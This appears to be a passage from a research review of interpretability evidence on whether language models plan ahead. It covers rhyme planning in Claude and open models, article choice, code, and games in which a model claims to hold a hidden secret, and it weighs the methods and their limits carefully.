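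Lindsey and colleagues also tried the "green" intervention at each position in turn, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" at the same position. It worked only at the newline, which fits the graph, since the candidate features were active only there. But the result may partly reflect the method. Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed both when they build graphs and when they intervene. If the position test did the same, the model couldn't have redirected its attention to the injected word. A word injected at a position from which the end of the line draws little information would then have had almost no way to affect the output.

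### How often does it work?

Lindsey and colleagues also tested poems other than the carrot couplet. They injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For a poem whose first line was about moonlight, for example, the "rabbit" injection produced "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Many of the new lines no longer rhymed. One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so either the 70% figure is slightly too high or the example is in the wrong list. The "hare" ending also suggests that the feature represents some of the meaning of "rabbit" and doesn't only make the model output that word.

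The 70% figure measures how often the model follows a plan that researchers inserted, not how often it plans by itself. The closest evidence on the latter is that features for planned words appeared in about half of the poems investigated. The paper gives two possible explanations for the other half: the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word, or the model may not always plan. The experiment can't distinguish between these. Because a transcoder has a limited set of features, failing to find one is only weak evidence that the model had no planned word.

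### A choice or a shortlist?

A commitment has to be settled, represented and used. The poem study gives good evidence for the last two. The hidden states at the newline represent "rabbit", and changing that representation changes the line.

The top row of the table shows that the word wasn't settled before the line began. All 500 untouched lines started from the same prompt, but about a third ended in "habit", a third in "it", and 22% in "rabbit". The entropy is about 2 bits, roughly the same as for a choice among four equally likely words. Even after "His hunger was like a starving", with one word to go, the 81–19 split leaves 0.7 bits. Lindsey and colleagues don't give the sampling temperature for the poem, though they used 1.0 in other experiments. A different temperature would change the exact shares, but the different endings from the same prefix show that the word was open at the setting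 they used.

Greedy decoding gave "rabbit" even though two other endings were more common. This can happen because taking the most probable token at each step doesn't always lead to the most probable ending. "His hunger was like a" may be the most likely opening even if most lines open differently and end in other words. The famous line is therefore a somewhat unrepresentative sample of what the model does with this prompt.

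If we say that the model chose each line's last word at the newline, "rabbit" for lines that end in "rabbit" and "habit" for lines that end in "habit", we are using a prophecy-like variable. The network's state at the newline was the same for both groups of lines, and the tokens sampled afterwards determined which word each line ended with.

The newline is better described as holding a shortlist of rhyme words. Two candidates are active together, each makes certain continuations more probable, and the words the sampler draws make one candidate a better fit than the other. For example, the "rabbit" features raise the probability of "like", and if the sampler draws "like", "rabbit" becomes a more natural ending. We'd expect roughly this from a late-choice program, which gets its next-word probabilities by averaging over the endings still possible. Backward planning can therefore happen without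 an early choice, though this doesn't prove that the network computes such an average.

Lindsey and colleagues' own wording is mostly compatible with this. They write that the model holds several possible planned words at once, and they call the newline features "alternative plans". They describe this as planning because the model considers several options and pushing it toward one changes what it writes, which is a reasonable use of the word. The mistake arises only when people retelling the result reduce the several plans to one and add that the model had already decided on it.

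The shortlist is also incomplete. Without intervention, 34% of lines ended in "it", and 30% still did when both "rabbit" and "habit" were suppressed, so that ending hardly depends on the two candidates in the graph. The omission may not be a mistake, since Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph back from a line ending in "rabbit".

The rhyme sound was much closer to settled than the word. "Habit", "it" and "rabbit" account for 90% of the untouched lines, and all three rhyme with "grab it". The rhyme features also seem to work separately from the candidates. When the line already contained "like a starving", suppressing the rhyme features led to animals that don't rhyme, such as "jaguar". In the freely written lines, it led to "blabber" and "grabber", which keep the "ab" of "grab" but lose the "it". An account in which the model settles only on a rhyme sound at the end of the first line,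 and chooses the word later, needs little or no information from later output.

Some words may be nearly settled before the model writes them. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one of the researchers gives the example of Claude answering "What do you call someone who studies the stars?" with "An astronomer". To write "An" rather than "A", the model has to anticipate a word that starts with a vowel. Few other answers would fit the question, so "astronomer" is probably closer to a commitment than "rabbit" is, although the model anticipates it only one word ahead.

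### Telling the two apart

The most direct test is to sample many lines from the newline, and the 500 untouched lines are already enough to answer the question for the carrot couplet. Lindsey and colleagues give no such figures for the other poems. If a first line allows only one sensible rhyme, 95% or more of the samples might well end in the same word, and it would then be fair to say that the model had almost fixed the word in advance. Repeating the test after each word of the line would show where the remaining uncertainty disappears. For the carrot couplet, we know only that the probability of "rabbit" was 22% at the newline and 81% after "starving".

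Smaller interventions would help show how the candidates compete. Suppose a researcher turned the "rabbit" features down gradually instead of setting them to minus ten times their normal level. If the network weighs its candidates against each other, the share of lines ending in "rabbit" should fall gradually too. If instead the strongest candidate takes over at the newline and the rest of the line follows it, small changes should make little difference until another candidate becomes the strongest, and then nearly all the lines should switch. The published interventions on the poem are too large to distinguish these two accounts, because both predict a big effect when a candidate is removed or overwhelmed.

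Researchers could also force the model to begin the line with words that don't suit the favoured ending. They could use a couplet that the model nearly always completes with the same final word. A model that has committed to that word should still tend to reach it, while one that merely tends to choose openings that lead to it should be more likely to end on a different word. The "green" experiment can't answer this by itself, because it changes the target word and leaves the model free to choose the words before it.

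### What the method can't see

The most serious limit for this question is that the researchers freeze attention patterns. An attribution graph can therefore show that information moved from the newline to the end of the line, but not why the later position attended to the newline, or whether a different word in between would have made it attend to something else.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The model correctly answers "B", for 1945. The graph shows the letter being copied from the option list but not how the model picked that option, which is the part of interest. Picking a listed answer is similar to picking one of several candidate rhymes. Attention consists of many parallel operations called heads, each with its own pattern. If the words "like a starving" cause some heads to draw more heavily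 on the "rabbit" information at the newline, that change could be what makes the model choose "rabbit" over "habit". The graph takes attention patterns as given, so it would not explain the change. It is therefore a better guide to which candidates the model considered than to how it chose among them.

Lindsey and colleagues also list more general limits. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. Even in those, error nodes account for a significant part of the computation. Each graph explains a single output token, so explaining a line of verse takes several graphs and some judgement about which words matter. They present the poem as proof that the mechanism exists in particular examples and make no claim about how common it is. Their evidence is stronger because they fixed the labels and groupings of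 features before measuring the effects of the interventions, and because they rely mainly on changes in the model's output, which are less vulnerable to faults in the transcoder. Even if many details of the graph were wrong, intervening on the "rabbit" features at the newline would still change how the line ends.

All of this evidence comes from one model whose internals outsiders can't inspect. Replications in open models have had mixed results. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports similar circuits, but *Where's the Plan?* finds that only one of the models it tested relies on the rhyme information at the line break.

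### A later Claude model

Anthropic returned to rhyming couplets in 2026 with a different method and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe a hidden state in ordinary English and another to rebuild the state from the description alone. A description scores higher the closer the rebuilt state is to the original. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions for a couplet show the model planning possible rhymes in advance and intending to end on "rabbit".

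This supports the earlier finding that the word is present before the line is written, and it doesn't depend on a transcoder or frozen attention. But the system that writes the descriptions is a capable language model. Given a hidden state with information about "grab it", it might work out the likely rhyme, just as a powerful probe could. The scoring offers some protection, since mentioning a rhyme that the state doesn't represent shouldn't help to rebuild it, but the score applies to the whole description, so false details can remain. In one example from Anthropic, a description quotes a phrase about a white jacket that never appeared in the text. Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes in the descriptions instead of trusting single statements.

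A description that names "rabbit" also doesn't give the probabilities of other endings. To find out whether the word is more firmly fixed in Opus 4.6 than it was in Haiku, someone would need to sample a few hundred second lines from the same newline and count how often each ending occurs.

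## Does the rhyme finding hold in other models and tasks?

Only Anthropic can repeat the poem experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but anyone can examine the hidden states of an open model. Several groups have looked for the same behaviour in open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Some report planning in every model they tested, while others found hardly any. Much of the disagreement comes from what each group counted as a plan, especially whether it looked for a rhyme sound or a rhyme word.

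### A sound and a word

Suppose the first line of a couplet ends in "fright". To rhyme, the second line has to end in the same sound. The first line fixes that sound, so a model that stores it at the newline is storing information about earlier text. An account of the model can include a variable for the required sound without referring to later output, because the prefix determines its value.

The first line usually leaves the word itself open, since "night", "light" and "bright" would all do. Let $W$ be the last word of the second line and $S$ its sound. A word determines its sound, so the uncertainty about the word splits into two parts:

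$$H(W \mid x_{\le t}) = H(S \mid x_{\le t}) + H(W \mid S, x_{\le t}).$$

At the newline in Claude's carrot couplet, the ending was uncertain by about 2 bits. Most of that, about 1.4 bits, came from the choice among "habit", "it" and "rabbit", which all have the required sound. The ending's sound was also slightly uncertain, because a model can store the required sound and still write a line that doesn't rhyme.

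An experiment that swaps one rhyme sound for another tests whether a model remembers and uses the first line. Showing that the model chose a word early requires experiments that distinguish between words that rhyme with each other, such as "night" and "light".

### Steering at the end of the first line

*What's the plan?*, by Jim Maar and colleagues, is the broadest of these studies, covering 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama series with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers chose ten families of rhyming words and had Claude write 105 first lines for each family. To steer a model from one family to another, they averaged the hidden states near the end of the first line over 85 lines from each family and took the difference between the two averages. They then added 1.5 times this difference to the hidden state at one layer and one position of a new first line. For each of 20 test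 lines, they sampled 50 second lines.

In all but two models, the steered lines rhymed with the new family about as often as unsteered lines rhymed with the original one. Those two were among the worst at rhyming even without steering. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is "a universal mechanism", present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters.

However, the position where steering worked in all the models was the last word of the first line, usually in the lower layers. Steering there may do little more than make the model treat "brick" as a word that sounds like "pain". A model that started its second line without having chosen its last word, and looked back at the first line only when it needed a rhyme, would respond in the same way. The result shows that the models use the sound of the first line's last word, which they have to do to rhyme at all.

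Steering at the newline is more informative because the newline token has no sound of its own, so rhyme information can affect the second line from there only if the model has first copied it to that position. Newline steering had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. It worked in both the base versions, which were trained only to predict text, and the instruction-tuned versions, which were also trained to follow requests.

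### Readable at the newline, but rarely used

*Where's the Plan?*, a similarly titled paper by Nicole Ma and Nick Rui, examines the newline more closely in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 series. Ma and Rui trained linear probes to predict the last word of the model's second line, which came on average about eight tokens after the newline. At that distance in general text, their probes did no better than predictions based on token frequencies. On couplets, probes at the newline did far better, and in the larger models they also beat probes at the first token of the second line. In Gemma 3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion.

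The general-text result shows that the probes weren't picking up something present in all writing. To test whether the models use the information, the researchers turned to activation patching. They wrote five pairs of prompts that differed in the last word of the first line, for example "fright" in one and "fear" in the other. They replaced the hidden state at one position with the state from the other prompt, and counted how often the second line then rhymed with the other prompt's word. These are the results for some of the models when they replaced the states at every layer:

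| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Patching the newline had a clear effect only in Gemma 3 27B, and the effect did not exceed 7% in any of the other 13 models. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, a probe could read the rhyme at the newline, but replacing the newline's state rarely changed the rhyme. Those models seem to get the rhyme from the first line's last word while they write the second line.

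Patching Gemma 3 27B one layer at a time shows that the information moves from the last word to the newline around layer 30 of 62. Patching at the last word worked well in the early layers but lost most of its effect around that depth, where patching at the newline began to work. Newline patching reached 63% at layer 33, with a wide 95% confidence interval (48% to 78%) because the pairs differed a good deal. Steering gave the same pattern with a larger set of test prompts.

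Ma and Rui traced this handover to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. They ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly the newline attended to the last word, then replaced the outputs of the highest-ranked heads at the newline. Replacing the top three did almost nothing, while replacing the top five changed the rhyme in 46% of lines. In a stricter test, they changed only the last word's state, recorded what each head then passed to the newline, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise unmodified run. The five heads changed the rhyme in 57% of lines, which is 90% of the effect of replacing the whole newline state at the best layer. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

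These heads copy information about a word that is already in the text. The newline might also hold candidates such as "night" and "light", but Ma and Rui counted every word that rhymed with the other prompt's word as a success, so their experiment can't show whether the newline holds specific words. On this evidence, Gemma 3 27B stores the required sound in an additional place, and we don't need a prophecy variable to describe that.

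Gemma 3 27B can plan using either the newline or the last word. When Maar and colleagues prevented it from attending to one of them, it still planned well. It struggled only when it could attend to neither.

### A replication that needed correcting

In the Claude study, injecting a word worked only at the newline. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) at first reported a replication in two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one test, Gemma had to supply the final word of a four-line poem whose third line ended in "about". Jacopin suppressed the features for words rhyming with "about" and injected a feature for "around" at each position in turn. The probability of "around" rose from about 5 in 100 million to 46% when the feature was injected at the last position of the prompt, but barely changed at any other position.

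As in Claude, the effect was concentrated at one position, but here it was the last position of the prompt rather than the newline. That position comes immediately before the rhyme word, so an intervention there can push the word straight into the output, and would work even on a model that chose every word at the last moment. A correction that Jacopin added in July 2026 acknowledges that the replication holds for the effect's concentration at a single position, but not for which position it is, and that the newline is causally inert in these models. Jacopin changed the term for the effective position from "planning site" to "commitment site", though an effect immediately before a word isn't evidence of an earlier commitment to it, in this report's sense.

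*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) followed up the rhyme finding with more models and controls. Random features also affected the output most at the final position, though their effect was far smaller. So the position of the largest effect mostly reflects where an intervention has the most direct route to the output.

The follow-up also tested the newline more fairly, by ending the prompt there and letting the model write the whole last line. Three models wrote 2,160 lines while Jacopin suppressed the expected rhyme and injected another word at the newline. The injected word appeared in 1,545 lines, and was the first word in 1,540 of them. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which opens with the injected word but still ends on the poem's own rhyme. The intervention was clearly strong enough to change the text, but it no longer affected the rhyme by the end of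 the line.

Jacopin picked features by the words they promote, so they may be good at producing a word immediately but bad at representing a plan. Jacopin therefore ran another test without the features, patching the newline's entire state at every layer between pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line. This test used only Gemma 2 2B, because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely on these poems. The other poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines with patching and 4 of 1,260 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The test would have detected an effect on more than about 1.4% of lines. The newline states of the paired poems differed measurably, so they contained some information about the third line's last word, but replacing them didn't detectably change the rhyme.

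This agrees with Ma and Rui's results for the smaller Gemma 3 models. Jacopin treats it as a limit on where the Claude finding applies, not a refutation. That seems right, since Gemma 3 27B behaves differently from the smaller models.

### Do the words in between lead to the rhyme?

A model that stores only a sound could still use it to choose the earlier words in the line, which would be backward planning for a sound. Maar and colleagues tested for this by deleting the last word from second lines that a model had written and asking the model to supply a new one without seeing the first line. One fragment was "And stood for years, enduring every", from a couplet whose first line ended in "brick". If the model often completes it with "trick" or another word that rhymes with "brick", the earlier words in the line already make that rhyme likely.

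In all 23 models, the new word came from the original rhyme family more often than expected by chance. The poem's subject could explain some of this, since a first line about a bird's wing may well lead to a second line about singing whether or not the model is preparing a rhyme. Steering helps rule this out because it changes the rhyme while the first line stays the same. With steering, the new word came from the new rhyme family nearly as often as it came from the original family without steering. For example, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it toward words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

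Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion with five Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Given 985 first lines, the largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. They then suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another sound. In the two largest models, this changed the ending to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time.

The test for backward planning used two lines, one that the model had written while steered toward a new rhyme and one that it had written without steering. The last word of each was deleted, and the model completed both lines while steered toward the new rhyme. If the model had written the steered line to lead up to that rhyme, it should have reached the rhyme more often from that line. It reached the rhyme about equally often from either line.

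The two tests measured different things. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so any hint about the rhyme had to come from the words of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen kept the steering on, which supplied the new rhyme and could have hidden a small contribution from the words. A large contribution should still have been visible, because the steered model missed the new rhyme more often than it hit it. Both results are therefore compatible with a weak tendency for the second line to lead toward its rhyme. Both studies also included Qwen3 models, so the choice of models can't fully explain why the results differ.

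The weak tendency may come mostly from the last few words. Maar and colleagues deleted only the final word, so their test would pick up a phrase such as "golden light" even if the rest of the line had nothing to do with the rhyme. In Gemma 2 9B, they also found two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second. In four couplets, these heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering's effect on the next word at points where steering changed the second line. But they usually contributed significantly only toward the end of that line.

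Hanna and Ameisen's attribution graphs for the larger Qwen3 models show a similar pattern. The model starts the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of the line, features that mark the end of a line of poetry become active and make the model attend back to the first line, which brings the rhyme sound forward. A late-choice program would write a couplet in much the same way, keeping the required sound in the prefix until it was needed.

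### Steering toward one particular word

An appendix to *What's the plan?* describes the experiment that comes closest to testing whether a model chooses a word early. Maar and colleagues tried to steer two models between "night" and "light", which rhyme. They looked for opening lines that strongly suggested one of the words, and kept the few for which the model ended the second line with that word at least 80% of the time. They computed the steering vector from the difference between the two groups' newline states, and tested it by sampling 500 second lines for "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight".

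Steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and at most 50 in Gemma 3 27B. The effect was weaker than that of steering between rhyme families, and the researchers suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models. The shift in Gemma 3 27B is still substantial, and rhyme sound alone can't explain it.

The effect may not come from a planned word, though. An opening line that strongly suggests "night" is probably about darkness or sleep, so the steering vector could contain that subject as well as, or instead of, the word. Pushing a poem toward darkness would make "night" more likely even if the model had not represented "night" as the ending. Researchers could check this by writing opening lines on the same subject for both words. Even if the effect does come from a planned word, it would show only that the newline influences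 the choice, not that it settles it.

Hanna and Ameisen found some features for specific words in Qwen3 14B when it wrote couplets. One feature, which promotes "night", sometimes became active before the model wrote "in the night". When they activated such features while models were continuing a children's story, the target word often appeared, and sometimes the words before it also changed to suit it, as in "had a recurring dream". This happened more in larger models, but few outputs combined the target word, coherent text and an adapted context. The features occurred in only a small minority of couplets and seem to prepare a short phrase, not a whole line.

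Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave Claude's carrot couplet to Gemma 2 2B. They count a model as planning for a later token if some feature at an earlier position meets two conditions:

- **Future-token encoding:** the later token is among those that the feature most strongly promotes.
- **Precursor influence:** suppressing the feature changes the next token and at least one token between it and the later one, and removes the later token from the text.

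Gemma 2 2B's second line was "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met both conditions before the last word. Features that promote "habit" began to affect the output only at the final step, when they combined with features for the sounds in "grab it" and for compulsion, as in "had to". Gemma and Claude can both complete this couplet with a rhyme, but Gemma seems to select its rhyme only at the final step. This result comes from one prompt and one small model, and the first condition would miss a plan that doesn't directly promote the word.

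### Choosing "a" or "an"

The clearest evidence of backward planning in an open model comes from a much simpler task. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen3 models descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" instead of the more common "a", the model has to predict that a word like "accountant" will follow. They used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which called for "an".

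When "a" was correct, all five models chose it more than 80% of the time. Only the 14-billion-parameter model did as well when "an" was correct, and the two smallest models always answered "a". Inside the largest model, the features for "accountant" were already active at the word "is", and they strengthened other features that promote "an".

Setting the "accountant" features to zero made the model less likely to choose "an". In examples that a model had got wrong, multiplying the relevant features by five made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", presumably because the models choose "a" by default.

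Hanna and Ameisen tested whether strengthening the direction for "accountant" promotes "an" simply because the two directions are similar. They held all the other features fixed, which left only the direct effect on the output, and the effect was much weaker. Most of it must therefore pass through other features, as expected if the model uses the later word to choose the article.

In a related task, models had to say how many animals were left after some had gone, writing "is" before 1 and "are" before any larger number. Some of the smaller models worked out the right number but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", so they could calculate the answer without using it to choose the verb.

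Maar and colleagues found that steering toward a different answer also changed the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models. In a small test, they asked Gemma 3 27B how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost, with the answer beginning "Now there". Steering at the question mark made the model write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When the researchers added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1". So the steering must have changed the number in some way other than through the verb.

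(This was one of the most successful prompts. Over the whole test set, steering changed the number in no more than 9% of cases.)

Adding "is" by hand resembles the forced openings that the previous section proposed for couplets. The model still gave the same answer despite the awkward verb, as we'd expect if it had committed to one. But the model didn't choose the number, because the prompt already fixes it as 7 minus 4, just as text in the prefix fixes the required rhyme sound.

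The choice of noun is slightly more open in the profession task. "A bookkeeper" would also fit someone who handles financial records, so if the sampler drew "a", a word like that would become the natural continuation. Hanna and Ameisen recorded only the most probable next token, so their results don't show how often this happens. If "accountant" has nearly all the probability at "is", we can fairly call it a commitment made one token in advance. But if it has 70%, the features represent a leaning, and the sampled article helps decide the noun.

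### Planning in code

Nainani and colleagues also applied their two conditions to 60 short Python problems that instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B could solve. They classified 24 of the solutions, 13 as planned and 11 as improvised. In many of the unclear cases, a later token already appeared in the prompt or the interventions made the model write nonsense. Because most of the solutions went unclassified, we can't estimate from these results how common planning is.

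In one problem, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. Just before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule, a feature was already promoting the "1" that would appear several tokens later. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket without giving a rule, and the program failed its tests. The feature affected the tokens leading up to the "1" as well as the "1" itself, so this counts as backward planning. However, the problem had specified the second element, so the prompt largely determined the index.

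Another problem involved a choice between two ways of writing a program. The model had to compute the tetrahedral numbers (the number of balls in a triangular pyramid), and did so with the formula

$$\frac{n(n+1)(n+2)}{6}.$$

Before the model wrote the opening bracket, one of its features promoted the "2" in the last factor. With this feature suppressed, the model instead began a function that calls itself. Both methods are reasonable ways to solve the task, so a representation of the "2" may reflect a choice of method that the problem didn't dictate. Sampling many programs from the same position would show whether that choice was already settled, but the published example compares only one normal output with one steered output.

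The base version of the model had features for both the "2" and a minus sign that belonged to an incorrect formula. It wrote the incorrect formula without intervention, but wrote the correct one when the researchers suppressed the features for the minus sign. The model represented two possible continuations at once, much as Claude did with "rabbit" and "habit".

The base version solved all 11 of the improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. Nainani and colleagues take this as a sign that instruction tuning improves planning that already exists, for instance by helping the model pick the right target. The numbers are small, and the comparison favors the instruction-tuned model because the researchers used only problems it could solve.

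### How can planning be both "universal" and "rare"?

Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal, while Hanna and Ameisen write that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in their largest model. The two groups set different standards:

| | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen |
|---|---|---|
| What a plan must represent | Properties of a later word, such as its rhyme family | A specific later word or concept |
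| Main intervention on couplets | A steering vector, usually at the last word of the first line | Rhyme features at the end of the first line |
| Test of backward planning | Whether the second line points to its rhyme when the first line is missing | Whether a steered line makes the new rhyme easier to reach than the original line does |

A model plans by the looser standard if it stores a sound that affects a few words before the rhyme. All 23 models seem to do this. The stricter standard requires a model to represent a goal and build a suitable context for it. The Qwen3 models do this with "an accountant", but apparently not across a line of verse. Neither standard requires the model to have settled on a word, so even if every model met both, that wouldn't show that models choose their rhyme words in advance.

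Comparisons between models also depend on the strength of the intervention. Jacopin points out that Maar and colleagues multiply every steering vector by the same number, although the vectors differ greatly in length. Jacopin measured lengths of 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. The comparison may still be fair, because hidden states also differ in size between models, and a vector made from a model's own states partly adjusts for that. But when one model responds weakly and another strongly, the difference may partly reflect the strength of the intervention.

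Size matters but can't be the only factor, since newline patching works in Gemma 3 27B and fails in Llama 3.1 70B, which is more than twice as large. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the training method may also play a part. In ordinary pretraining, a model always continues from the correct text, so "an" is already there when it has to predict "accountant", even if the model would have written "a". It is penalized slightly for predicting the wrong article but never has to continue from it. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output does make it continue from its poor choices, which could encourage more planning. None of these experiments tests that idea by comparing the same model before and after such training.

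## Are some choices left open until the words that reveal them?

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes/no questions. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, consider a chatbot as the first player. They argue that when the user tells it to think of an object without naming it, the chatbot goes along with the request but doesn't settle on an object. It makes up each answer to fit the earlier ones, and every object that still fits remains possible. They describe these objects as "in superposition", but take no position on whether the model represents them.

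They support this with a simple check. After the user gives up and the chatbot names its object, the user can have it regenerate that response. Sometimes the chatbot will name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well, which a player who had really thought of an object would never do. The change shows that the object was still undecided when the user asked for it.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a cleaner version. The model secretly "chooses" a number from 1 to 10, replies only "DONE", and answers some questions. The experimenter keeps the temperature at 0 until the last question, which asks for the number, then raises it for the answer. Every game therefore has the same hidden states up to that point, so if the model gives different numbers in different games, no earlier state can have held the number for its particular game. Getting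 the same number every time wouldn't prove that the model had chosen it early, because the model may favour that number when asked for one.

These games test early choice more directly than couplets do, because the chatbot says it has already chosen and every later answer is supposed to depend on that choice.

### Adding up the yeses

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10. They wrote the model's acknowledgement for it, then asked whether the number was $i$, with 200 separate trials for each $i$. If the model really holds a number $x$ and answers honestly, it says yes exactly when $x = i$, so

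$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{asked about } i) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} P(x = i) = 1.$$

This is true even if the model strongly prefers some numbers, as long as $x$ doesn't depend on the question that follows.

For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05. Their output was "no" for nearly every number, although one of the ten had to be right. Huang and colleagues suggest that these models just estimate whether a guess is likely to be correct, and any single guess is usually wrong.

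A sum near 1 doesn't show that a model has chosen a number, since a model that answered yes to each of ten numbers 10% of the time would also reach 1. With ten numbers, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 1.085, which is within sampling error of 1, but it scored 2.18 with three numbers and 0.08 with twenty. With three numbers it answered yes about 73% of the time on average, which is impossible for an honest player with one number in mind. Its score near 1 with ten numbers therefore looks like a coincidence.

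Huang and colleagues also played a longer game in which the model thinks of an object and answers questions comparing it with others, such as whether it is heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself within 250 questions in 86.5% of games. When they told the model its object at every step and gave it the correct rankings, it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games. Most of the contradictions therefore seem to come from poor comparisons or lapses in following instructions, not from the lack of a stored object, which Huang and colleagues consider the main cause.

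Their third test uses a magic trick. The researchers tell the model to think of four numbers, repeat them to make eight, and then move and discard numbers. Along the way the model must set one number aside, and the trick guarantees that the last remaining number will match it. The researchers again wrote all the acknowledgements, so the model produced nothing until it had to name the two numbers. Without written reasoning, the best model named a matching pair in 26% of trials, and most models did so in less than 6%. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, succeeded in all 150 trials.

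DeepSeek-R1 didn't need to choose any numbers during the trick. It could pick four after the final instruction and apply all the steps to them. Nothing earlier in the conversation depended on the numbers, so a choice made in the last turn can explain this success without a prophecy variable.

### Asking one game several questions

In hangman, the host thinks of a word and shows where each correctly guessed letter occurs. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) had models host the game for four turns, then copied the conversation into separate branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. The five candidates were the revealed word and four others, all of which fitted the letters and blanks shown so far. To pass, the model had to confirm the word it had revealed and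 reject the other four, without having leaked the word earlier.

In an ordinary conversation, once the model has said that the word isn't "planet", that answer becomes part of the prefix, and the model can take it into account in later answers. Separate branches prevent this because every question follows the same prefix, so the model can coordinate its answers only through something that the prefix already determines.

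Four open models with access only to the visible conversation each played 50 games at a temperature of 0.3 and passed between 2% and 12% of them. A host with no chosen word would sometimes pass by luck. If only the five candidates remained and the host treated them as equally likely in each branch, it would confirm the revealed word a fifth of the time and reject the other four with probability $0.8^4$, for a pass rate of about 8%.

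The models failed in different ways. The smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss tended to deny every candidate, while the larger one often confirmed several in hangman. In a second task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness and answered a medical trainee's questions about symptoms. There, the larger gpt-oss also tended to deny every candidate, and Qwen3 32B often revealed the illness.

### What does the impossibility proof rule out?

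Baldelli and colleagues also present a proof that such failures are unavoidable for what they call a public-only agent. This agent draws each reply $y_t$ from a distribution that depends only on the visible conversation so far, $H_{t-1}$, and the user's latest message, $x_t$:

$$y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, x_t).$$

The agent is supposed to choose a secret $s$ before the first question. The rules of the game then give exactly one correct reply, $R(s, H_{t-1}, x_t)$, at each turn. According to the theorem, no public-only agent can guarantee both of the following:

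- **Hidden-state consistency:** for some fixed secret $s$, every reply is the one the rules require.
- **Public underdetermination:** until the rules single out the secret, the conversation leaves at least one other secret possible.

To prove this for a number-guessing game, suppose the conversation so far leaves both 3 and 7 possible, and the user asks whether the secret number is greater than 5. The agent must say no if the secret is 3 and yes if it is 7. But the conversation is the same in both cases, so the agent's reply has the same distribution. That distribution can't give "no" every time and also "yes" every time, so the agent must sometimes be wrong for at least one of the two secrets.

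The argument assumes that the secret could be 3 in one game and 7 in another after exactly the same conversation. This assumption fails for an agent that always plays as if its number were 7. The agent satisfies both requirements as written, because all its replies fit 7 and the conversation leaves other numbers possible until the user's questions eliminate them. Its replies would be wrong if its secret were 3, but that never happens.

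The proof establishes that a public-only agent can hold a secret only if the secret is a function of the prefix. The same limit applies to hidden states.

So the secret need not always be 7. It could depend on the exact wording of the user's request, or on words the model sampled in its own first reply. For example, a model could use 7 whenever its reply began with "Sure" and 3 whenever it began with "Okay". Shanahan and colleagues mention a remedy of this kind, in which the chatbot records its object in the visible dialogue in coded form. The rules of the game would still allow every number, but a user who worked out the code would know the answer.

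At low temperature, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o comes close to having a constant secret. These are the shares of trials in which it said yes when Huang and colleagues asked about each number from 1 to 10:

| Temperature | 6 | 7 | 8 | All other numbers combined | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 20% | 60.5% | 12.5% | 15.5% | 1.085 |
| 0.4 | 16.5% | 86% | 4% | 3% | 1.095 |
| 0.1 | 8.5% | 89.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.985 |

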